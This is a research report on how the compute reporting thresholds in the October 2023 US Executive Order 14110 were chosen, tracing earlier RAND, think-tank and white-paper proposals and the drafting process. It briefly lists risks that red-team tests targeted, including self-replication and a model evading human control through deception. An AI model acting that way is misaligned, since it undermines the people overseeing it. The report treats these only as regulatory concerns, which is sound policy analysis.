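# How the Compute Thresholds in the October 2023 US Executive Order on AI Were Chosen

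## What the order said about computing power

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...", on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal agencies. Most of this one assigned tasks to those agencies, such as writing safety standards and bringing AI experts into government, but it also required companies that trained very large AI models, and anyone who owned a very large computing cluster, to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

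Biden's order set three thresholds of computing power for its reporting duties: 10^26 operations for training a general model, 10^23 operations for training a model mainly on biological data, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The White House does not appear to have published a derivation of any of these numbers.

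### Who had to report, and what

The scheme is in section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two reporting requirements.

The order required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models to report to the government. It used that term for broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Companies had to report any current or planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it. They also had to report who owned and who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology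 was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication.

The other reporting duty covered hardware. Companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" had to report any large-scale computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. The duty to report models named only companies, so on a plain reading a university had to report a big enough cluster but not a model it trained, however large.

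Biden based both duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president demand reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and punishes wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the government needed the information to judge whether the defence industry could get and rely on such models.

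The order required companies to report on their models "on an ongoing basis", whereas BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Still, companies only had to report. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and that Biden had left open what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

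### The three interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the "technical conditions" for models and clusters that would determine who was covered. The Secretary was to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The three numbers were interim thresholds that applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

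| What the threshold covered | Amount of computing | Other conditions | Reused for foreign cloud customers in 4.2(c)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, in total | None | Yes |
| A model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations, in total | None beyond the type of data | No |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, for training AI | Machines in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 Gbit/s between them | Yes |

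Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and AI developers mostly train with them. Chips can also do much of the same arithmetic on integers (whole numbers). If the order had counted only floating-point operations, a developer could have kept part of a training run out of the count by moving it to integer arithmetic, which is presumably why the order counts both. The definitions in section 3 are broader than engineering practice because they cover any "mathematical operation or assignment". An assignment stores a value, and engineers normally leave assignments out when they count operations.

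The order does not define "primarily" or give a percentage at which a mixed dataset becomes primarily biological. Section 3 defines "omics" and "synthetic biology" but not biological sequence data, which record the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins. The natural reading of "primarily" is more than half, so a general language model with some protein sequences in its training text would have been subject to the higher threshold of 10^26 operations.

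The cluster condition required the machines to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by fast networking. Two sites in different cities, each with half the threshold capacity, would not have counted as one cluster. "Transitively" means that a chain of links is enough. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. Capacity was measured as a theoretical maximum, so an owner had to use the speed on the chip maker's data sheet, even if the machines ran much slower in practice.

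That speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, because the same chip does more operations per second with fewer bits. The order doesn't specify the number of bits. Data Center Dynamics raised the problem at once in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* and guessed that the White House meant 16-bit numbers, the usual choice in AI. On that assumption, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) put the threshold at around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

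### Totals and rates

The two thresholds for models are totals. They count every operation in a training run from start to finish, whether it lasts a week or a year. The threshold for clusters is a rate, the number of operations that the machines could carry out each second. The relation is that of distance to speed, and a formula from the European Commission (2025), in guidelines for the EU's own AI law, connects them:

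C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold has an N × H of 10^20, so at full utilisation it would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for general models. Real runs are slower. Tim Fist of CNAS assumed 30% utilisation, which he called typical for this kind of work, and calculated around 40 days.

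Journalists have confused the two units. CIO Dive, a trade publication, gave the threshold for models as 10^26 "floating point operations per second" in its report on the signing. The Associated Press made the same mistake in a widely reprinted story of September 2024. The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (5 September 2024) includes the words "per second", and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* adds "100 septillion calculations each second". The Murphy Institute's copy, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gives the correct unit, so more than one version of the story circulated.

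Reading 10^26 operations as a rate per second is a large error, since that rate would take a million clusters of the size in the order, or about 50 billion H100s on Morrison Foerster's figures. The abbreviations probably contribute to the confusion, because engineers write "FLOPs" for a number of floating-point operations and "FLOPS" for a number per second.

### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

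Section 4.2(c), which dealt with foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies, combined a threshold for total computation with one for the rate of computation. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose, within 90 days, a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Reports had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information. Biden used a different legal basis for this section, invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks in a letter to the Speaker of the House (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

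Until the Secretary decided which models had such abilities, a model qualified if it required more than 10^26 operations *and* its developer trained it on a cluster that met the conditions in the table, including the 10^20 rate. Section 4.2(b) required a report for passing either the model or the cluster threshold, but 4.2(c) required one only if a customer passed both. Fist concluded that a foreign developer could avoid the report by training an equally powerful model for longer on a smaller cluster. A cluster just below the threshold takes hardly more time than one just above it, and at 30% utilisation a cluster of half the threshold size reaches 10^26 operations in about 77 days.

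Section 4.2(c) omits the biological threshold. An American company that trained a model on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations exceeded the threshold in 4.2(b), but a foreign laboratory that did the same on rented American machines would not have triggered a report under the interim test. This may be because the emergency that Biden invoked as the legal basis concerned cyberattacks, which have little to do with models of DNA or proteins. That is an inference from the text, though, and the drafters may have overlooked the gap.

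### Estimating a training run in advance

The wording of section 4.2(b) covers any model that "was trained" with more than the stated amount, in the past tense, yet the duty in 4.2(a) extended to training that a company had only planned. A company therefore needed a way to work out the size of a run before starting it. For large language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

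A token is the unit of text that a model reads, typically a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) has an early version of the rule, with the number of tokens written as batch size times training steps. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter accounts for about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.

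A worked example comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how best to divide a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of data. By one of its methods, the right amount of data for a model with 1 trillion parameters is 26.5 trillion tokens. The total is then

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (26.5 × 10^12) = 1.59 × 10^26 operations,

which is over the threshold for general models. With 16 trillion tokens the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^25 and stay just under. For comparison, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about one 318th of the threshold by Morrison Foerster's count.

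The European Commission recommends the rule only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and developers of these models should count only the active parameters. *Thomson* (2026) does this when checking its own mixture-of-experts model against the EU's threshold.

Section 4.2(b) does not specify whether a developer's total had to include later fine-tuning or the computing used to generate artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines are more detailed. For the largest models, they count fine-tuning, as well as the generation of artificial data unless the data are publicly accessible. They exclude safety tests and failed experiments, and accept estimates within 30% of the true figure.

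### Dual-use foundation models and the numbers

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model without giving a figure for computing power. The model must have been trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. It must have "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards against misuse. Scharre's explanation was that others can cheaply remove such safeguards with further training.

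The order therefore had two tests, one of ability and size in 3(k) and one of computing power in 4.2(b), and the text does not make clear how they fit together. Morrison Foerster thought that any model over either computing threshold probably counted automatically as a dual-use foundation model. BIS read the order differently. Under the permanent rule it proposed in September 2024, the duty would apply to dual-use foundation models that also met the technical conditions.

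The choice hardly matters for general models, because any trained with more than 10^26 operations would almost certainly have had tens of billions of parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model with only 10 billion parameters would need about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than sixty times the data in the worked example.

The two readings give different results at the 10^23 threshold. A model with 5 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, but is still too small to meet the definition. A model of protein sequences may also fail the definition's requirements of broad data and a wide range of contexts, and Fist took the biological threshold to be aimed at such narrow models. On BIS's reading, developers of many of the models that the lower threshold seems designed to cover would have had nothing to report.

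## Numbers proposed before the order, spring to September 2023

The figure of 10^26 operations was public about four months before Biden signed the order. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that works extensively for the US government, gave the figure to Congress in June 2023. A group of 24 researchers, some of them from AI companies, used it in July, and Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott used it again in September. All of them offered it as an example, and none showed a calculation behind it.

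### RAND's first figures

On 8 March 2023 Matheny, who had worked in the White House before moving to RAND, gave a Senate committee eight recommendations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). One was to treat the high-performance computers used for AI as critical infrastructure and to consider rules for tracking where the hardware went and how its owners used it. He did not propose a threshold for the amount of hardware or the size of a training run.

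Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This implied a limit, but nobody outside OpenAI could apply it precisely, because the company had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took.

On 19 April, Matheny proposed reporting requirements for AI companies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his written testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Companies would have to report AI clusters with more than 1,000 chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters. Matheny wanted to keep bad actors away from advanced AI systems. His legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Biden used six months later. He introduced the figures with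 "e.g." and didn't explain why he chose those sizes.

He left the figures out of his spoken opening statement and asked only for reports on clusters, training runs and models "above a certain size" (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

### The unsigned memo

The same three figures appear in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an anonymous, undated memo. Matheny wanted companies to report their large clusters, training runs and models, whereas the memo would require them to obtain licences. Anyone who gathered more than 1,000 specialised AI chips would need a licence, and would have to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report large training runs to the government. The developer would need another licence to carry out such a run. After training, an independent evaluation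 would determine whether the developer could release the model. The requirements would be looser for a chatbot on a web page than for a downloadable model.

Unlike Matheny's testimony, the memo gives a reason for the figure of 10^27 bit operations. It was "just beyond the current frontier", so the rule would affect only a few developers, and a run of that size would cost more than $10 million. The limit of 100 billion parameters is meant to catch developers who stay under the other limits by training a model in segments, since the finished model would still be large.

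The memo's main text makes 10^27 the threshold for both reporting and licensing, but its appendix uses that figure only for licensing and puts the reporting threshold at a lower, unspecified level.

The memo lists three legal routes: conditions on federal contracts and grants, existing laws, and new legislation. The existing laws include 50 USC 4555, the codified form of section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The memo calls using section 705 "novel, though credible," and says it would suit tracking hardware and "perhaps also" tracking the creation of models. Biden's order used it for both purposes.

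The memo was written roughly between mid-April and mid-July 2023, so it may date from slightly before or after Matheny's April testimony. It cites a research paper from April 2023 and refers to a "recent" request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Fortune reported that request on 12 April (Meyer 2023, *The U.S. government would like to know what its A.I. rules should*). The memo also describes LLaMA, a language model whose weights had leaked, as Meta's "most recent powerful AI", which stopped being true when Meta released Llama 2 in July.

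It is less clear who wrote the memo. Much of the evidence points to RAND. Matheny's April testimony has the same three figures, the same unusual unit and the same law. Alstott's September testimony shares twenty consecutive words with the memo, listing dangers that AI could "hasten", from bioweapons to "other threats not yet conceived". Matheny also told the Senate that "we need a licensing regime", according to an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews that Low (2023) reposted in *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*.

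This evidence doesn't settle who wrote the memo, because policy staff in Washington share drafts and borrow from them. Someone at RAND may have written it, or RAND's witnesses may have used a text from somewhere else. Without a named author or a draft history, this report treats the memo as unattributed. Its ideas did spread, and the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey of legal powers used its three labels, "AI Hardware", "AI Creation" and "AI Proliferation", to mark which parts of oversight each power could serve.

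### What 10^27 bit operations means

Neither Matheny nor the memo's writer defined a "bit operation". The likeliest meaning is an operation multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so that one 16-bit multiplication counts as 16 bit operations. The export controls on AI chips that the US introduced in October 2022 rated chips in much the same way, by multiplying speed by bits per operation. On that reading,

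operations = bit operations ÷ bits per number

and the threshold depends on the number format:

| Bits per number | 10^27 bit operations, in ordinary operations |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 16 | about 6 × 10^25 |
| 8 | about 1.3 × 10^26 |

The conversion is an inference, and nobody at RAND is known to have published it. If it is right, the April figure was a little lower than the order's 10^26 for a developer using 16-bit numbers, the usual choice at the time, even though it looks ten times higher.

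A chip typically works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A limit in bit operations has the practical advantage of adjusting for this, because each 8-bit operation counts half as much. Biden's order counts every operation as one, whatever its size, so a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits reaches 10^26 in about half the time on the same machines, without necessarily getting a better model.

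### June: the first 10^26

Matheny testified again on 22 June, before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he again listed clusters of more than 1,000 chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters, but changed the figure for training runs to 10^26 operations. This is the earliest known proposal of that number as a reporting threshold. He no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act and asked that the government "require" the reports.

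Matheny gave no reason for the change. He may only have wanted a more familiar unit. Dividing 10^27 by either 8 or 16 gives 10^26, to the nearest power of ten. If so, 10^26 began as a rounded conversion of a number that someone had set just above the largest existing models. But Matheny may equally have picked a new number, and the testimony is consistent with both explanations.

The three limits in his list differed greatly in strictness. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, well over the limit for models, but its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. According to the unsigned memo, a few dozen existing models had over 100 billion parameters. Matheny's parameter limit would therefore have covered systems that were already common, while apparently none of them reached his limit for training runs.

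The limit of 1,000 chips was low too. At the speed implied by Morrison Foerster's conversion, 1,000 H100s would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, even running constantly at their theoretical maximum. Nobody could have derived these figures from one another. They look like separate guesses at what counts as "large" for hardware, training and finished models.

### An example in a white paper

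*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two weeks after Matheny's June testimony, used 10^26 twice in an appendix. The paper discussed safety standards, registration and reporting, and possibly licences for "frontier" models, meaning general models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

The 24 authors included staff of several AI companies. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Another author worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. None listed Anthropic, though its co-founder Jack Clark appears in the acknowledgements for his feedback. Tim Fist of CNAS, who later analysed the order's thresholds, was also an author. According to a note on the first page, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" by the person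 or their employer, so it would be wrong to call 10^26 OpenAI's or DeepMind's proposal.

Appendix A deals with the legal definition of a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for licensing above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", as quoted in the article that Low reposted, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a test that a developer could apply before training began, but they knew of no rigorous way to predict which planned models would be dangerous. They wrote that they had no "definite recommendation" and listed options.

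The simplest option was to presume that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computation might be dangerous, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The argument for this rule was that it is simple and objective, and that developers plan their computation carefully enough to know in advance whether it applies. More computation also tends to go with broader abilities. And because computation is expensive, a developer who can afford that much can probably afford to comply.

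Later in the appendix, the group used the same figure for an exemption instead of a trigger. Because any definition would probably cover too much, it suggested exempting all models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", mainly to spare small companies and universities. A trigger covers any developer who passes 10^26, whereas an exemption only excludes developers below 10^26 and leaves the rest of the definition to determine which others are covered. The two readings of Biden's order differ in the same way. Morrison Foerster treats 10^26 as a trigger, while the Commerce Department treats it more like an exemption.

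A footnote in the white paper uses published estimates of how much computation a dollar buys to put the cost of 10^26 operations at "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone". Hardly any university could pay for such a run, which makes the exemption plausible. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the unsigned memo's figure of $10 million for 10^27 bit operations. At the white paper's price of about a dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^27 bit operations would cost about $62 million at 16 bits and $125 million at 8 bits, six to twelve times the memo's figure.

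The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because $10 million is the memo's minimum. The lower number may come from the memo's description of how developers made the leading models of the day, with several thousand chips running for over a month. If 5,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, thirty days cost $7.2 million. At 30% utilisation and the chip speed implied by Morrison Foerster's conversion, the chips would carry out about 8 × 10^24 operations in that time, an eighth of the 16-bit equivalent of 10^27 bit operations. The memo's $10 million therefore looks more like the cost of an existing model than of one beyond the frontier.

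Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed limit would become less effective over time. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so models under the limit become more dangerous each year. They suggested lowering the limit by formula as models improve on standard tests, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. They also noted that a developer could publish a model trained just under the limit, and someone else could then train it past the limit. They thought this might be addressed by light rules on publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the limit. If the limit were 10^26 operations, those rules would start at 10^24 or 10^25.

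They also considered limits with no fixed number. A regulator could cover only models likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. Some of the authors preferred to cover only models that use more training compute than any system in use. These limits would change as the technology advanced, but a regulator would have to keep deciding which differences between models matter.

The appendix gives no evidence that danger starts at 10^26. The group thought that no general model to date had dangerous enough abilities, so they had no example to measure from, and their number instead covers models larger than anyone had tested.

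### September: Alstott's testimony

By then Congress was considering broader schemes. According to Lawfare, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. On 19 September Alstott, who had worked in the White House before joining RAND, as Matheny had, testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats.

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott proposed heavier duties than Matheny had for developers of models above 10^26 operations. They would have to protect the models from theft during and after training and undergo an independent assessment of the threat to national security, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. If a model failed, the government could hold up its development and release. Separate rules for clusters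 of more than 10,000 advanced chips would require reporting the clusters, securing them and checking the identity of anyone running a very large computation.

Alstott justified 10^26 only by calling it "several times larger than any AI system made before". If "several" means three to five, he put the largest existing training run at between 2 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 operations. He therefore set the number relative to existing models, as the memo's writer had done. He didn't explain why the limit for clusters had risen tenfold since June, although a footnote describes his testimony as building on Matheny's.

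The figure of 10^26 was again missing when Alstott spoke at the hearing. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that he kept the 10,000 chips but described the models only as "several times larger" than today's. No senator asked about either number. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican present, said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, then wondered whether even that was an overstatement. He asked who should be in charge. Alstott suggested several possibilities, including the Commerce Department and in particular its Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the permanent reporting rule the following year.

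### Checks on cloud customers

A limit on training runs is hard to enforce if the developer rents the machines, so several of these proposals gave cloud companies a role in enforcement. In April Matheny proposed that the Defense Department's contracts with cloud providers require "know your customer" checks on all customers before they trained large models. In June he extended the idea to federal contracts in general. Alstott tied the checks to the size of the cluster instead of to contracts.

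Export controls were another motive. CNAS (2023) warned in a 7 October commentary that people barred from buying advanced chips could still train models by smuggling chips or by legally renting cloud computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), also from October, argues more broadly that computing power is a good point for overseeing AI, because frontier models need so much of it and cloud companies supply much of it. Biden's cloud rule covered only foreign customers, while Matheny and Alstott proposed that providers check every customer.

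### What a matching number proves

The proposals resemble the order to different degrees:

| Proposal | Training run | Cluster | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips | Report |
| Unsigned memo, undated | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips | Obtain a licence |
| Matheny, June 2023 | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | Report |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 10^26 floating-point operations | None | None settled |
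| Alstott, September 2023 | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips | Secure the model and submit it to assessment; report the cluster |
| The order, October 2023 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | 10^20 operations per second | Report |

Four of the six rows contain 10^26, but this is weaker evidence that these documents influenced the order than it seems. If the largest models took a few times 10^25 operations, as Alstott's remark implies, then 10^26 was the next power of ten. Anyone who wanted a round number above every existing model would probably have chosen it without reading any of these documents. A match on a less round number, such as 7 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence.

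Other resemblances are less likely to be coincidences. In April Matheny had already combined reports on training runs, reports on clusters and the Defense Production Act, which together make up most of section 4.2(a) and (b). The white paper's list of dangerous abilities includes "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model contains almost the same phrase. The drafters of the definition probably had the white paper, or something copied from it, in front of them. This makes it more likely that they had also seen 10^26 in its appendix, but it doesn't show that they took the number from there.

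Matheny and Alstott knew people in the White House from their time there, and RAND staff reportedly helped with the order itself. Their testimony may have given officials the number, or it may have repeated one that officials were already discussing. The dates don't show which happened, and the public documents would look much the same either way.

None of the proposals matches the order's cluster threshold. RAND's witnesses proposed limits in numbers of chips, whereas the order's limit is in operations per second. By Morrison Foerster's conversion, it is about five times Alstott's limit and fifty times Matheny's. None of the proposals includes the biological threshold of 10^23 either. Alstott spent much of his testimony on biological weapons, but his only numerical limit in that field was for the length of synthetic DNA that suppliers should screen. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately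 excluded narrow models from their definition, including models that optimise the virulence of pathogens, and thought more targeted rules would suit such models better. The unsigned memo also leaves data useful for designing bioweapons to "a separate effort".

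## Who drafted the reporting rules and who was consulted

No public account names the person who chose any of the three thresholds. A Biden official told reporters that existing models would fall below the threshold for general models, according to Time magazine as cited by Morrison Foerster, but nobody involved is known to have said who proposed it. Officials have described other parts of the drafting on the record, and some further details come from anonymous sources and a leaked draft. The main dispute is over how much of section 4 came from RAND.

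### The White House staff

The White House announced on 21 July 2023 that Biden would sign an order on AI, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *Foreshadowing Biden's AI Executive Order?* (2023). He signed it 101 days later. Boak and O'Brien's Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* (2023) quotes Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, as saying Biden had told his staff that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace".

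The official with the clearest link to the reporting rules is Ben Buchanan. He left a Georgetown University professorship for the White House in 2021 and became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. A year later he explained the order's use of the Defense Production Act in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast. He spoke of the order as something "we" had done and called Elizabeth Kelly, who later led the government's AI Safety Institute, "a key partner" in it. He didn't discuss the thresholds, so any claim that he chose the numbers would be a guess.

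Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, seems to have had a more senior role. He described Biden's interest in AI to Boak and O'Brien when the order came out. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan credited Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with giving his group "top cover", meaning political protection, though he was talking about his White House years in general. Reed probably sponsored the order and left the technical conditions to others, but this is an inference.

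The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, also worked on the order. Aaron Bartnick, an assistant director there, led a portfolio that included this work, according to an introduction by the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats* describes Buchanan as an adviser to the office. Neither source connects the office to section 4.2.

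Some of these officials had already written rules about computing power. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. Research on scaling laws published that year, which related a model's performance to the computation used to train it, had helped convince him. He said four colleagues shared this view when they arrived at the White House in 2021: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. The group spent the next two years putting export controls on AI chips in place.

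Those controls also relied on numerical limits, and Buchanan said he would "love mulligans", or second attempts, "to get technical parameters right". He said that the performance density of chips, a measure the government adopted in 2023, would have been better in 2022. The White House therefore didn't need an outside organisation to suggest a limit based on computing power. Buchanan isn't known to have said whether he or his colleagues calculated the limits in the order.

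A White House official told ABC News that Biden was "involved at every turn", according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. The known examples have little to do with computing power, and none suggests that he had a view on whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. Reed said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned that a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien reported that such fakes led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content, and that he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

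### Meetings with companies and researchers

The chief executives of leading AI companies came to the White House in May 2023 to discuss voluntary safety commitments. According to Buchanan, officials then worked on these with the companies, which returned with the commitments in July. The companies promised independent red-team tests of their systems before release and public reports on them. By Buchanan's count, 15 companies had made commitments by June 2024.

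Buchanan said that the order "built on" these promises by using the Defense Production Act to obtain much more detailed test results than the companies published. His account links the commitments to the duty to report red-team tests in section 4.2(a), but not to the thresholds. He mentioned no amount of computing power when describing the companies' promises, and he didn't say that the companies discussed one.

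Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco in June. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials. Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden's science advisory council and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Scientists talked to Biden about AI in physics and in forecasting extreme weather.

Advice also reached the administration through Barack Obama. Aides to Biden and Obama told NBC News, as The Blaze relayed, that Biden asked Obama to consult with his team after the two men spoke in June. Obama then gave his views on the order to Zients, Reed and Sullivan. An Obama aide told ABC that the former president had talked to leaders of AI companies, campaigners and leading researchers to inform the administration's approach. The aides were unnamed and didn't describe any specific proposal. There is no evidence that a company or researcher suggested a compute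 threshold in these conversations, though one could have.

Several companies had publicly supported the general approach. Microsoft proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies in a policy document on governing AI. Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives suggested an international body to oversee AI projects "above a certain capability". Semafor, a news site, described both proposals in September 2023 but gave no figure for either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that scholars and AI laboratories had supported a threshold based on computing power, but this does not show that anyone proposed a particular threshold to the White House.

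The closest public link between the laboratories and a number is still the example of 10^26 in the July white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, later told the Associated Press that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before the order. The story, which KSL carried, doesn't include the names of the people behind the measure. No known account describes a company, or a researcher outside RAND, giving the White House any of the three numbers.

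### The cloud rule in September

On 22 September 2023, more than a month before the signing, Semafor reported that the order might require cloud companies to tell the government when a customer bought more than a certain amount of computing, under rules that the Commerce Department would write. Semafor cited people familiar with the order and said the details could still change. The White House declined to comment.

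The reporting rules followed the example of banking, where firms must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a company in the Middle East started building a powerful language model on Amazon's machines, the report would give American officials early warning.

The rule that Biden signed was narrower than the plan Semafor had described. Under that plan, a large enough purchase of computing would trigger a report, and foreign customers were a particular concern but apparently not the only one. Section 4.2(c) covered only foreign customers, and only when they trained certain large models. The drafters may have narrowed the rule after September, or Semafor's sources may have simplified a rule that was always meant for foreign customers.

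Several people may already have known of the cloud rule by 22 September, three days after Alstott proposed identity checks on users of large clusters in his Senate testimony. If so, officials had probably been working on the rule before he testified. The White House is therefore unlikely to have got the idea from his testimony, although RAND could have suggested it privately at any time, and Matheny had made a similar suggestion publicly in April.

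Before the order was finished, Semafor's reporter argued that better algorithms, a problem Anderljung and colleagues had also raised, might make a threshold out of date by the time the Commerce Department chose it. Looking for other signs of dangerous work instead would have required cloud companies to spy on their customers, some of whom were competitors. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, might have had to report a start-up that was using Microsoft's machines to build a rival to ChatGPT.

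Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, had a more basic objection. Facial recognition and other tools that had already caused harm needed much less computing power than large language models and would probably escape the rule. Kapoor called the approach "very shortsighted" as a response to harm. Biden's order partly addressed the first objection by requiring the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. It didn't address Kapoor's, because updating the threshold doesn't help if computing power is a poor measure of the harms he described.

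### The leaked draft of 23 October

Ten days before the signing, lawyers at Mintz in Washington expected fewer compulsory duties than the final order imposed. They wrote on 20 October that people familiar with the drafting expected the order to rely on voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems and to make cloud companies track the developers of certain models.

The draft dated 23 October went further. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) described it as a 111-page document that required developers of powerful systems to report their training and testing to the government. It seems more likely that the earlier sources knew only part of the text than that the drafters added this duty in the last few days. A reporting duty based on the Defense Production Act would need legal review and would have been difficult to add to so long an order at the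 last minute.

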